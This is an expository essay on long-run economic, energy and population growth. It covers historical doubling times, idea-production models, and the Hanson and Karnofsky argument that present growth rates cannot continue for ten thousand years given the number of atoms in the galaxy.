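# Economic growth trends as evidence that the present era is historically unusual

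## Growth rates, doubling times and the long record

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. For most of history it was so slow that hardly anyone could have noticed it within a lifetime. Over the last two centuries the world economy has grown by a few percent a year. Economists, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether growth will continue at about its present pace, fade, end in collapse, or become much faster than it has ever been. Their forecasts bear on whether people alive now live at an unusual point in history, and whether that gives them unusual influence over what comes after.

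### Measuring growth

Economists usually measure a country's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value that its producers add in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. Comparing output across years and countries requires correcting for inflation and for differences in the cost of living. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* does both by using international dollars, a hypothetical currency in which one dollar buys the same goods in any place and any year. Output corrected for inflation is called real output, and it can grow much more slowly than output in current dollars. In current dollars, world output reached $118 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. That was 6% more than the year before. Real growth in 2025 was 3.5%, according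 to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Changes in prices and exchange rates account for most of the gap. From here on, "output" and "growth" mean real output and real growth.

Total output can rise because there are more people or because each person produces more, and its growth rate is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. In 2023, world output grew by 2.8%, population by 0.9% and output per person by 1.9%, according to the World Bank and United Nations figures in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*.

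A second distinction is between countries that already use the best available technology and those that do not. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, defines frontier growth as growth among the richest countries of a given period, usually represented by the United States. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Poorer countries can grow faster than that for a while by adopting techniques already developed elsewhere, which is called catch-up growth. For 2026, the IMF expects growth of 2.1% in advanced economies, 3.7% in emerging and developing ones, and 3.1% for the world as a whole. The world figure therefore combines frontier growth with catch-up growth, which ends when a country reaches the frontier.

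Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. A quantity that grows by g percent a year doubles in roughly 70/g years (70 is 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, rounded). At 3.1% growth, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling takes 35 years at the American per-person rate of 2%, and 700 years at 0.1%.

Doubling times also show most clearly how the main candidate patterns of growth differ. The table below follows three imaginary economies through five doublings. Each economy takes 100 years to double the first time.

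| Output rises from | Exponential (years) | Hyperbolic, B = 1 (years) | Levelling off, ceiling at 40 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 50 | 104 |
| 4 to 8 | 100 | 25 | 113 |
| 8 to 16 | 100 | 12.5 | 136 |
| 16 to 32 | 100 | 6.25 | 249 |
| All five doublings | 500 | 194 | 702 |

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and therefore a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy raised to the power B. With B = 1, each time the economy doubles, its growth rate doubles and its doubling time halves. If the first doubling takes 100 years, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy can do that, but one might follow such a curve a long way first. Any B above zero also leads to infinity at a finite date, though a smaller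 B takes longer. A comment under Ben Garfinkel's post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* puts B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, which would make each doubling take about 68% as long as the one before.

In the last column, the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below a ceiling of 40, so the economy never doubles a sixth time. Its first three doublings take 317 years, compared with 300 for the exponential economy. Nobody living through those three doublings could tell the two economies apart with data as rough as most historical data.

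### The record since AD 1

Few people have tried to estimate world output over thousands of years. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, finds only two attempts that come close to best practice. One is the series that the economist Angus Maddison began and the Maddison Project continues. The other is De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which multiplies estimates of population and output per person.

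The AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times based on De Long's series. They fall from about 1,000 years to 15 and 20. Christiano wrote in the comments that he had not looked into how De Long arrived at the numbers, so the table checks the list against dates interpolated from De Long's figures, assuming a constant growth rate between the years De Long gives. The last row extends the record with World Bank figures, at purchasing power parity, that Statistics Times (2024) reproduces. The growth column is 70 divided by the doubling time in years.

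| Doubling since AD 1 | Christiano's length (years) | Ends about | Length from the series (years) | Average growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1040 | 1,040 | 0.07 |
| 2nd | 600 | 1585 | 545 | 0.13 |
| 3rd | 200 | 1773 | 188 | 0.37 |
| 4th | 100 | 1863 | 90 | 0.8 |
| 5th | 40 | 1904 | 41 | 1.7 |
| 6th | 40 | 1941 | 37 | 1.9 |
| 7th | 20 | 1961 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 8th | 15 | 1976 | 15 | 4.7 |
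| 9th | 20 | 1997 | 21 | 3.3 |
| 10th | over 20, unfinished | 2017 | 20 | 3.5 |

Christiano's rounding is accurate, but scholars dispute the early figures. De Long himself warned that the close agreement among population sources "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

Even if its estimates are right, the series is less smooth than a list of ten numbers suggests. Output first passed twice its AD 1 level around 1040, fell back below that mark in the thirteenth century, and crossed it again only in the 1320s. Counting from the second crossing, the first two doublings took about 1,325 and 260 years instead of 1,040 and 545. The starting date also matters, because De Long estimates that output nearly tripled in the thousand years before AD 1, which makes the first doubling after that date a slowdown.

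The later rows depend on how new goods are counted. Standard measures value the output of 1800 at recent prices, without adjusting for the fact that nobody in 1800 could buy a telephone or an antibiotic at any price. De Long judged that about three-quarters of world spending in his day went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore added an extra fourfold rise in output per person since then, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. Christiano used the version without this adjustment, which De Long labels "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that standard measures understate modern growth. With the adjustment, eleven doublings fit between AD 1 and 1998 instead of nine, and the last three take about 13, 15 and 18 years.

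The newest row is also slightly uncertain. At purchasing power parity, which gives more weight to poorer and faster-growing countries, world output doubled between 1997 and 2017. At market exchange rates, it took until 2021 to double from its 1997 level, or 24 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, shows world output doubling between 2000 and 2019.

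Under all of these choices, doubling times fell from many centuries to a couple of decades, then stopped falling about fifty years ago. The shortest doubling in the table ended in 1976, and the two since then have both taken longer. With De Long's bonus for new goods, the shortest doubling comes about ten years earlier, and the later ones are again longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes the same pattern in growth rates, which rose roughly in step with the size of the economy over the long run and then fell well behind that trend.

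Population growth accounts for much of the rise in total output. In De Long's figures without the bonus, world population grew 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700, while output per person grew only 1.5-fold. Between 1700 and 2000 each grew about tenfold, so total output grew about a hundredfold. American output per person, however, has grown at a steady 2% a year since 1870, with hardly any acceleration. Writers can therefore see either accelerating or steady exponential growth in overlapping stretches of history, depending on whether they plot total world output since AD 1 or frontier output per person since 1870.

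### Ideas and the technology equation

Most modern explanations of growth start from the fact that ideas are what economists call non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Only one person at a time can use a given drill, but many can use its design. Roodman quotes Thomas Jefferson, who compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another: someone who lights a taper from Jefferson's "receives light without darkening me". The American economist Paul Romer built this property into growth theory and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for it (Jones 2019, *Paul Romer*).

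Because ideas are non-rival, doubling everything in an economy, ideas included, more than doubles output. Economists call this increasing returns. If a world doubles only its workers, factories and skills, output doubles, because it has in effect built a copy of its economy that can use the existing ideas. If it also doubles its technology, in the sense of getting twice as much from the same inputs, output quadruples. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) derives the long-run growth rate from increasing returns.

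What remains is to say where new technology comes from. Much of the literature answers with one equation, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Jones:

growth rate of technology = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale.

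The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the growth rate of technology rises when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. At λ = ¾, it multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.7, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta), the difficulty parameter, determines how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. At β = 0, they get no harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. At β = 2, each time technology doubles, the growth rate from a fixed number of researchers falls to a quarter of its previous value.

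Steady growth with a positive β therefore needs ever more research. For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) calls this ratio the returns to research effort. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), take research effort to have grown by about 4% a year since 1930. At that rate, if λ is ¾ and technology grows by 1.5% a year, β has to be 2 and the ratio is 0.375. Each extra percentage point of growth in research effort then adds a little over a third of a point to the growth of technology.

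The same equation can produce several of the patterns that people see in the record, depending on how research effort, R, changes. If research effort stops growing while β is 2, each doubling of technology takes four times as long as the last, so the growth rate falls toward zero, though technology keeps rising without a ceiling. If research effort grows at a constant rate, technology settles into exponential growth. If a richer world supports enough extra research to outweigh the added difficulty, growth speeds up, as in the hyperbolic column of the first table. The difficulty parameter β is easy to confuse with the scale effect B. B measures how strongly growth rises with size overall, while β is one of the factors that determine B, and a higher β lowers it.

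### Three separate claims

Discussions of the growth record often conflate three claims that need different evidence. Roodman touches on all three in his study, observing that a doubling in 19 years would have been unthinkable in the Middle Ages, that even steady exponential growth looks implausible far enough into the future, and that the present is a "moment of potential leverage".

The claim that present growth is unusual compared with the past depends on historical data like those in the table above. Whether growth can last is a separate question about future limits, since even a historically ordinary growth rate can be temporary. If output doubled once every thousand years, the pace of the first millennium, it would multiply by 2^1000 over a million years, a number with 302 digits.

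The claim that we live at a pivotal time is about how much influence people now have over the long-run future. It does not follow from the other two claims, because growth could be both unprecedented and short-lived while the people living through it had no more influence over the distant future than their grandparents did. Inferring unusual influence from unusual growth requires a further premise, such as that choices made during rapid change tend to last.

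On where growth goes from here, six views recur in the literature:

- Growth at the present rate cannot last ten thousand years, because there are not enough atoms within reach.
- Growth can continue even so, because economic value is not tied to quantities of matter.
- Limits on energy, or damage from overshooting them, will end growth and may reverse it.
- Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, so the slowdown of the last fifty years is probably a pause, as Christiano expects.
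- Growth keeps a roughly constant rate for long periods and changes in a few large jumps, the view of the economist Robin Hanson, beginning with Hanson (2000).
- Modern growth was a single rise that drew on temporary forces such as rising education, and it is now fading, a possibility that Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, lays out for the United States.

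## Energy use, population and invention as further measures of how unusual the present is

Long-run output figures depend on how economists value new goods, whereas energy use and population are measured in fixed units, joules and people. The last two centuries look no less unusual on these two measures, so the valuations alone do not explain why the period stands out. Growth in both energy use and population has, however, slowed considerably since about 1970.

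### Energy

Energy historians count primary energy, meaning the energy in fuels, wind, flowing water and (in the more complete series) food and fodder, before anyone turns it into useful heat or work. The world now uses hundreds of exajoules (EJ) of primary energy a year. One exajoule is a billion gigajoules (GJ), and one person's food supplies about 3.6 GJ a year.

Leaving out older energy sources makes growth in energy use look faster than it was. Around 1800, coal and other commercial sources supplied less than 5% of the energy that people used beyond their own food, according to Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*. A series that counts only those sources starts at less than a twentieth of that total. *An energy-based macroeconomic model validated by global historical series since 1820* (2020) notes that most estimates published before the work of the economic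 historians Kander, Malanima and Warde also left out food and fodder.

In the table below, the rows up to 1800 come from a historical appendix to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), those for 1950 and 1960 from the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, and those for 1973 and 2017 from *Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution* (2021). The last row is the current level implied by a forecast in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), a press release from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Where a source gives only a total, the per-person figure is that total divided by world population. The sources differ in what they include, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

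| Date | World energy use (EJ a year) | Growth since previous row (% a year) | Use per person (GJ a year) | Growth per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Holocene, about 9700 BC | 0.03 | – | 6.2 | – |
| 3000 BC | 0.19 | 0.03 | 7.1 | 0.002 |
| About 1800 | 18 | 0.09 | 18 | 0.02 |
| 1950 | 90 | 1.1 | 36 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 139 | 4.4 | 46 | 2.5 |
| 1973 | 256 | 4.8 | 65 | 2.7 |
| 2017 | 583 | 1.9 | 77 | 0.4 |
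| About 2025 | 664 | 1.6 | 81 | 0.6 |

World energy use has grown about 37-fold since 1800. Syvitski, Waters and colleagues estimate in *Extraordinary human energy consumption and resultant geological impacts* that people have used about 22,000 exajoules since around 1950, compared with 14,600 in the previous 11,700 years. On those figures, people used about 60% of the energy they have consumed since the last ice age within one long lifetime.

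The ancient energy figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each is a population estimate multiplied by a guess at what one person ate, burned and fed to animals. De Long's output series also starts from population estimates, which he took from the economist Michael Kremer, according to the background note to *What We Owe the Future*. The energy and output figures for years before about 1800 are therefore partly the same evidence counted twice. Records for the nineteenth century are better. Malanima finds that total energy use grew by a factor of 3.5 to 4 between 1820 and 1913, or about 1.4% a year, and that use per head grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

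Energy use per person has risen only about 4.5-fold since 1800, much less than output per person, partly because pre-industrial people used most of their energy as food and heat. Motive energy, which turns wheels and pulls loads, was about 200 kilowatt-hours per person a year before industry, and work animals supplied 140 of them. By 2017, according to *Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution*, the world average was 4,400 kilowatt-hours, counting electricity and engines, and the American average was 20,400. Motive energy per person had therefore grown 22-fold for the world and about a hundredfold for the United States.

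Energy use grew fastest between 1950 and 1973. The growth rate then fell by more than half, and Our World in Data now puts it at around 1% to 2% a year. Wood Mackenzie expects use to rise another 8%, peak at 717 EJ in 2035, and fall to 672 EJ by 2060, but this forecast depends on how quickly electricity replaces fuels.

*Global inequality in energy consumption from 1980 to 2010* (2013) reports that energy use in developed countries had largely stabilised, and that most of the world's increase came from developing countries such as China. Energy use per person still varies widely between regions. Malanima's figures for 2016, converted to gigajoules a year, are about 305 per person in the United States and Canada, more than 150 in western Europe, and about 34 in Africa. The African figure is only about twice the world average before industrialisation. A large part of the growth in energy use,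 as in output, is therefore poorer countries catching up.

National figures probably overstate the levelling off, because a country that closes its steelworks and imports steel uses less energy at home without the world using any less. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy cites a study of Switzerland in which much of the apparent saving came from moving industry abroad. World totals don't have this problem, and they also show a slowdown.

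### Population

About 4 million people were alive 12,000 years ago and about 600 million in 1700, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). Over that period, the population grew by an average of 0.04% a year, a rate at which it doubles about every 1,750 years. Most of the other rates in the table below come from the population milestones in that article and in Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023).

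| Period | Population growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1700 | 0.04 |
| Early 9th to mid-16th century | 0.1 |
| 1700 to 1805 | 0.5 |
| 1805 to 1927 | 0.6 |
| 1950 to 1987 | 1.9 |
| 1963, the fastest year | 2.2 to 2.3 |
| 1987 to 2022 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 0.9 |
| 2022 to 2061, projected | 0.6 |
| 2100, projected | −0.1 |

Population growth before 1700 varied greatly around its long-run average. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* finds that growth became about 4.6 times as fast after 4700 BC, and that population later stayed at 190 to 200 million from about 100 BC to AD 500.

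Demographers explain the modern surge in population, and its end, by the demographic transition. For most of history, women had many children and many of those children died. As health improved, deaths fell first while births stayed high, so population grew quickly. Later, births fell as well. The average woman had more than five children in the 1960s and has about 2.3 now, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). On this account, fast population growth lasts only until births fall too.

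The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline. Population had already peaked by 2024 in 63 countries and areas with 28% of the world's people, including China, Germany, Japan and Russia. The United Nations puts the chance of a world peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in its 2013 estimate.

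The United Nations has lowered its population projection in each recent edition. In 2019 it expected the population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. In 2022 it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 a slightly lower peak in 2084. The 2024 edition is still the latest because budget cuts have delayed the next one to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

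Newer data suggest that the next edition's projections will be lower again. China's population is already 9.6 million below the 2024 projection, according to Wood Mackenzie. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and the doctoral student Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026, and that on present trends population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Their estimate, reported in APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, is close to the United Nations' low-birth scenario, in which population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

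In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso describe how world population, plotted over thousands of years, would form a brief peak if births stay below replacement, with a steep fall following the steep climb. A stable population needs about 2.1 births per woman. If the world average settled at 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and population would halve in two generations, or roughly sixty years. For comparison, the fastest doubling on record, from 2.5 to 5 billion, took 37 years.

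An earlier book, W. W. Rostow's *The Great Population Spike and After* (1998), applied the same image to the population growth rate. Quartz's *Much of the modern world is explained by one population spike*, which reproduces Rostow's chart, gives growth of about 0.02% a year in the early 1400s, 0.33% in the mid-1700s and about 2% at the peak, which it dates to 1970. The growth rate therefore peaked more than half a century ago, though the population itself is still decades from its peak.

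How steeply population falls will depend on whether birth rates recover. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a downward trend in fertility in 219 of the 236 countries they examined, with no sign of stabilisation in any of them. The United Nations assumes a slight rebound in many countries where fertility is already low, but for 24 countries with very low fertility and populations past their peak, it puts the probability that fertility returns to 2.1 within thirty years at 0.1%. Our World in Data notes some tendency for fertility to rise again at high levels of development, but leaves open whether it would reach replacement. The evidence for a population peak this century is strong. The decline after it is much less certain, because projecting it means extending about sixty years of falling birth rates over several centuries.

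### Invention

Invention has no natural unit, so one crude way to measure it is to count entries in reference books. In *This Can't Go On*, an essay on how long present growth can last, Holden Karnofsky observes that 553 of the 654 pages of *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery* cover the years after 1500, although the book begins in 4 million BC. He also cites a dataset, starting in 800 BC, that rates historical figures by how much space reference works give them. It has over ten times as many science entries after 1500 as before.

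Counts of inventions and discoveries depend on what evidence survives and what authors find interesting. A recent discovery usually has a date, a named discoverer and a published description, while nobody knows who first fired a clay pot. Karnofsky accepts that reference works may favour the recent past but thinks the overall impression is right, partly because economic growth has a similar pattern. Economic growth can't support the counts here, however, because they are meant to test whether the present is unusual without relying on output.

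Still, the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole contrast. Even if all 101 of Asimov's pre-1500 pages covered only the time since writing began, about 5,000 years ago, they would average roughly two pages per century, compared with more than a hundred per century since 1500. Some of the difference reflects the larger number of people available to discover things, so the contrast per person is smaller. More seriously, a count split at 1500 cannot show whether invention was faster in 1990 than in 1890, and the case for continuing acceleration depends on such comparisons.

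Measurements of performance allow finer comparisons. Murphy plots how much light lamps give for each watt of power, from candles through gas lamps and incandescent bulbs to LEDs. He estimates the trend roughly as a tenfold rise per century, or 2.3% a year. LEDs are about ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs and within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. If efficiency kept rising 2.3% a year, lamps would reach that limit in less than fifty years.

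Power stations have improved more slowly. *Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution* puts the efficiency of electricity generation at 32.7% in 1973 and 37.0% in 2017, a gain of about 0.3% a year. Neither lighting nor power generation shows the rising rate of improvement we would expect from acceleration. But they are poor measures of invention as a whole, because efficiency has an upper limit and inventors can move on to new kinds of device. Computer chips, for example, improved far faster than lamps over the same decades.

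### Which growth rates have already peaked

Population and energy use are higher than ever, but their growth rates peaked at about the same time as that of world output. Population grew fastest in 1963, energy use grew fastest between 1960 and 1973, and world output completed its fastest doubling in 1976. These peaks are related, since extra people use energy and produce goods. But slower population growth explains only part of the slowdown in energy use. Growth in total energy use has fallen by about three percentage points since 1960–73, and slower growth in energy use per person accounts for about two of them.

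Hyperbolic growth does not fit the record since the 1960s. The world's population has more than doubled since 1963 and its energy use has more than doubled since 1973, yet both are growing at less than half their peak rates.

Acceleration has resumed after longer interruptions, including the six centuries around the Roman Empire when population stood still, and this could be a reason to expect it to resume again. But the current slowdown has a different cause. Ancient populations had high birth rates and high death rates, so they could grow again as soon as fewer people died. Population growth is slowing now because families are small, and better food or medicine would do little to change that.

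The present is still highly unusual. Population is growing more than twenty times as fast as it did on average before 1700, and energy use more than fifteen times as fast as it did between 3000 BC and 1800. It is unclear whether the rate of invention has passed its peak, because page counts are too coarse to show this and the lighting and power-station series cover only a small part of technology.

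## The argument that present growth cannot last ten thousand years

Fast growth began only recently, and in 2009 Robin Hanson argued that it must also end fairly soon. If the world economy kept growing by a few percent a year, within ten thousand years, roughly as long as people have farmed, each atom in the galaxy would have to support many economies the size of today's.

### The arithmetic

Hanson first made the claim in a passing remark about wages. He wrote that people will "eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms", and that the speed of light limits how quickly they can reach more atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a post for Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. Hanson replied with numbers in *Limits To Growth*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

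Robin Hanson assumed that the world economy doubles every fifteen years. Over ten thousand years it would double about 667 times, multiplying output by roughly 10^200. He estimated that our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light-years, contains about 10^70 atoms. Output would then equal 10^130 of today's economies for every atom. Since today's economy supports about 10^10 people, each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living, one person 10^140 times as rich, or some mix of the two.

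A doubling time of fifteen years matches only the fastest doubling on record. The two most recent doublings each took twenty years, but even at that rate, output would grow by a factor of about 10^150 over ten thousand years, or 10^80 present-day economies per atom.

Karnofsky uses more cautious numbers. He assumes growth of 2% a year, his estimate for frontier growth. After 8,200 years, output would be 1.02^8200 times its present size, or about 3 × 10^70. To count atoms, he starts from the highest estimate he found for the mass of the galaxy, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the Sun, and divides it by the mass of a hydrogen atom:

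(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30 kg) / (1.67 × 10^−27 kg) ≈ 5.4 × 10^69 atoms

Treating everything as hydrogen, the lightest atom, overstates the number of atoms, as does starting from the highest mass. Even with this overstated count, the economy would have to be about six times its present size for each atom, or three times if we round the count up to 10^70.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) credits the argument to Hanson and calculates that 2% annual growth for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times present-day output for every atom in the galaxy. That growth would multiply total output by 10^86, so his result implies about 10^67 atoms, some 500 times fewer than Karnofsky's count. MacAskill's implied count looks low, since a hundred billion stars, each with as many atoms as Hanson gives the solar system, would make 10^68. With Karnofsky's count, output per atom would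 still be about 2 × 10^16 times the present-day output of the whole world.

The exact number of atoms matters little because an economy growing at 2% a year becomes ten times as large every 116 years. A tenfold error in the count therefore moves the limit by 116 years, and the difference between the two counts moves it by about 320 years.

The argument also assumes that one atom cannot support as much value as several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky defends this premise in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He imagines a second of someone's life worth as much as a year of world output, then a year made up of such seconds, and then one person living such a year for every atom in the galaxy. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds (Karnofsky's post mistakenly gives 3 × 10^8), so that galaxy would be worth 3 × 10^77 present-day economies. At 2% annual growth, the economy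 would reach that size in about 9,000 years.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias estimated that if physics allowed people to turn the Sun's protons and neutrons into light, that light could store about 10^97 bits. If every bit were worth as much as the whole present-day world economy, and the galaxy had 10^11 stars like the Sun, 2% growth could last about 12,600 years. Ten thousand years is therefore not a hard limit, but using matter more efficiently would not be enough to go far beyond it. To sustain 2% growth for 100,000 years, each atom would have to be worth about 10^790 present-day world economies.

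This argument is not a proof, and Karnofsky says he never meant it as one. Hanson qualified the premise when he restated the argument in his book *The Age of Em*. In a passage that Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* reproduces, he calls such growth physically impossible "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies", which leaves open whether it is possible for minds that value things very differently from us.

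It is also unclear what "output" would mean over such a long time. New goods already complicate comparisons with 1800, and MacAskill notes that vanished goods do too, since someone with an overwhelming taste for dodo meat would have been better off centuries ago. Physical measures don't solve the problem because, as he points out, the US economy grew by about 50% in twenty years without using more energy. Karnofsky deals with this by defining 2% growth as 2% more each year of whatever makes today's output valuable. If official statistics stopped tracking that, they could in principle show 2% growth for much longer, and the argument would limit only the growth that people have reason to care about.

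### A budget of doublings

Karnofsky's factor of 3 × 10^70 is about 2^234. On his assumptions, the world economy can therefore double only about 234 times, and the growth rate determines how soon it reaches that limit.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time to use 234 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 693 years | 162,000 years |
| 0.7% a year | 100 years | 23,400 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,200 years |
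| 3.1% a year, the IMF's forecast for 2026 | 23 years | 5,300 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 620 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 234 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 19.5 years |

Karnofsky rounds the last two figures up, to at most 250 and 20 years.

The growth rate in the first row is close to the farming-era average that MacAskill gives in *What We Owe the Future*. Even growth that slow would use up the budget in less time than our species has existed. Hanson makes a similar point in the Overcoming Bias post *This is the Dream Time*, also from 2009. If income doubled only once a century for a million years, it would double 10,000 times and grow by a factor of about 10^3000.

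Over a million years, 234 doublings work out to average growth of about 0.016% a year. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* uses Hanson's numbers this way as part of its argument that growth must be close to zero in the long run. This conclusion is more secure than any particular date for the end of present growth, since the average over a million years would be very low even if many more doublings were possible.

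### Expansion into space

The budget counts the whole galaxy as available from the start, although nobody could travel more than 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

Suppose settlers leave Earth in every direction at the speed of light. After t years they have reached everything within t light-years, a sphere with a volume of (4/3)πt³ cubic light-years. That volume is growing by 4πt² cubic light-years a year, a growth rate of 3/t. Territory therefore grows by 10% a year after 30 years, 2% after 150 years and 0.1% after 3,000 years. After the first 150 years, an economy that grows at 2% a year is growing faster than its territory.

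This calculation assumes that matter is spread evenly through space and that settlers can use it as soon as they arrive. Slower ships would reach less matter, but the amount reached would still grow at a rate of 3/t, because the ships' speed cancels out when the increase per year is divided by the total. For territory to keep growing at a constant percentage rate, the ships would have to keep getting faster, and the speed of light rules that out.

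The galaxy would allow less growth than the formula implies because it is a fairly flat disc. Once settlers had filled its thickness, their territory would grow only as the square of time, at a rate of 2/t. One commenter under Hanson's post reached the same rate by assuming that an economy uses up everything behind its frontier, so that only the surface of the sphere remains productive. Under that assumption, growth falls below 2% after 100 years instead of 150. Another commenter calculated that a civilisation storing nearly as much information as physics allows would produce so much heat when converting new matter that the need to get rid of it would limit how fast the civilisation could expand.

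Expansion into space therefore accounts for only a small part of the growth. Between year 150 and year 8,200, territory expanding at light speed doubles about 17 times, while an economy growing at 2% doubles 230 times. The other 213 doublings would have to come from getting more value from each atom within reach. If people never left the solar system, its 10^57 atoms would still allow 189 doublings, enough for 6,600 years of growth at 2%. The rest of the galaxy would add only about 1,600 years.

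### How growth could end

Karnofsky describes three possibilities if growth cannot continue at its present rate. In stagnation, growth slows and eventually stops. In an explosion, growth first speeds up and the economy approaches its limits within a few centuries or much less. In a collapse, a catastrophe kills everyone or sets civilisation back so far that it never recovers today's level of growth. He adds that "maybe something else will happen".

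He is right to leave the list open. The budget requires only that doublings minus halvings never exceed about 234, and many futures that meet this condition do not fit neatly under any one of the three names. Even an explosion is an incomplete ending, since an economy that has used its budget in 250 years must then level off or shrink.

A very slow decline in growth also fits Hanson's argument. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and halves every 5,700 years. The economy would then double no more than 234 times, however long it lasted. Growth would slip from 2% to 1.98% over the next century and would still be about 1.8% after a thousand years. This decline counts as stagnation in Karnofsky's sense, but nobody alive today would experience it as stagnation. Someone who expects about 2% growth for the next thousand years can therefore accept Hanson's argument in full.

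The economy could also grow ever more slowly without reaching a maximum size. If it expanded into space and grew only as fast as its territory, it would get larger every year, but its growth rate would keep falling toward zero.

Cycles are also possible, because every halving of output makes room for another doubling. At 2% a year, output grows about 7.2-fold in a century. An economy that then lost 86% of its output would be back where it began, and could repeat the cycle for as long as people survived the collapses, without output ever reaching its limit. Mixtures of these patterns are possible too, such as a collapse followed by thousands of years of slow growth and then explosive growth.

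Karnofsky doubts that gradual stagnation is the most likely outcome, because the long historical record shows growth accelerating. That argument is separate from the atom count, and it has to account for the slowdown of the last fifty years. The atom count limits how long fast growth can last, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion rather than a slow decline, or to expect either this century.

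### One of the eighty fastest centuries

Based on the same budget, Karnofsky thinks the present century will probably be at least one of the roughly 80 fastest-growing centuries of all time. A century of 2% growth uses about 2.86 of the 234 doublings, so at most about 82 future centuries can grow that fast, unless output falls in between. Among past centuries, only the twentieth grew at a comparable pace.

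This reasoning depends on how fast the world economy grows over the rest of the century. Only about 55 centuries could match this one if growth averages 3% over the whole century, compared with about 163 if it averages 1%. The ranking depends less on the premise about value per atom. If there were an economy the size of today's for every bit of light in the commenter's scheme, the limit at 2% growth would rise from 82 centuries to about 126.

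Karnofsky also assumes that there will not be many centuries of decline, as he acknowledges in a note. But only severe declines would change the result much. Each extra century of 2% growth beyond the limit would require output to fall by 86% at some other time, so doubling the number of fast centuries would take 82 such collapses.

The present century would rank eightieth, close to the worst rank these assumptions allow, only if growth stayed near 2% until the budget ran out. If growth fades from here and never recovers, the twentieth and twenty-first centuries will remain the two fastest-growing. If growth explodes in a later century, that century could use most of the budget, leaving few others able to match the present one. An explosion before 2100 would probably make this the fastest-growing century of all.

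How unusual it is to be among the fastest 80 centuries depends on how many centuries there will be. Humans have lived through about 3,000 so far. MacAskill expects Earth to remain habitable for something like a billion years, or ten million centuries. If civilisation lasted that long, the fastest 80 would be about one in 125,000. If it ended within a few hundred years, this century would be unusual only compared with past centuries.

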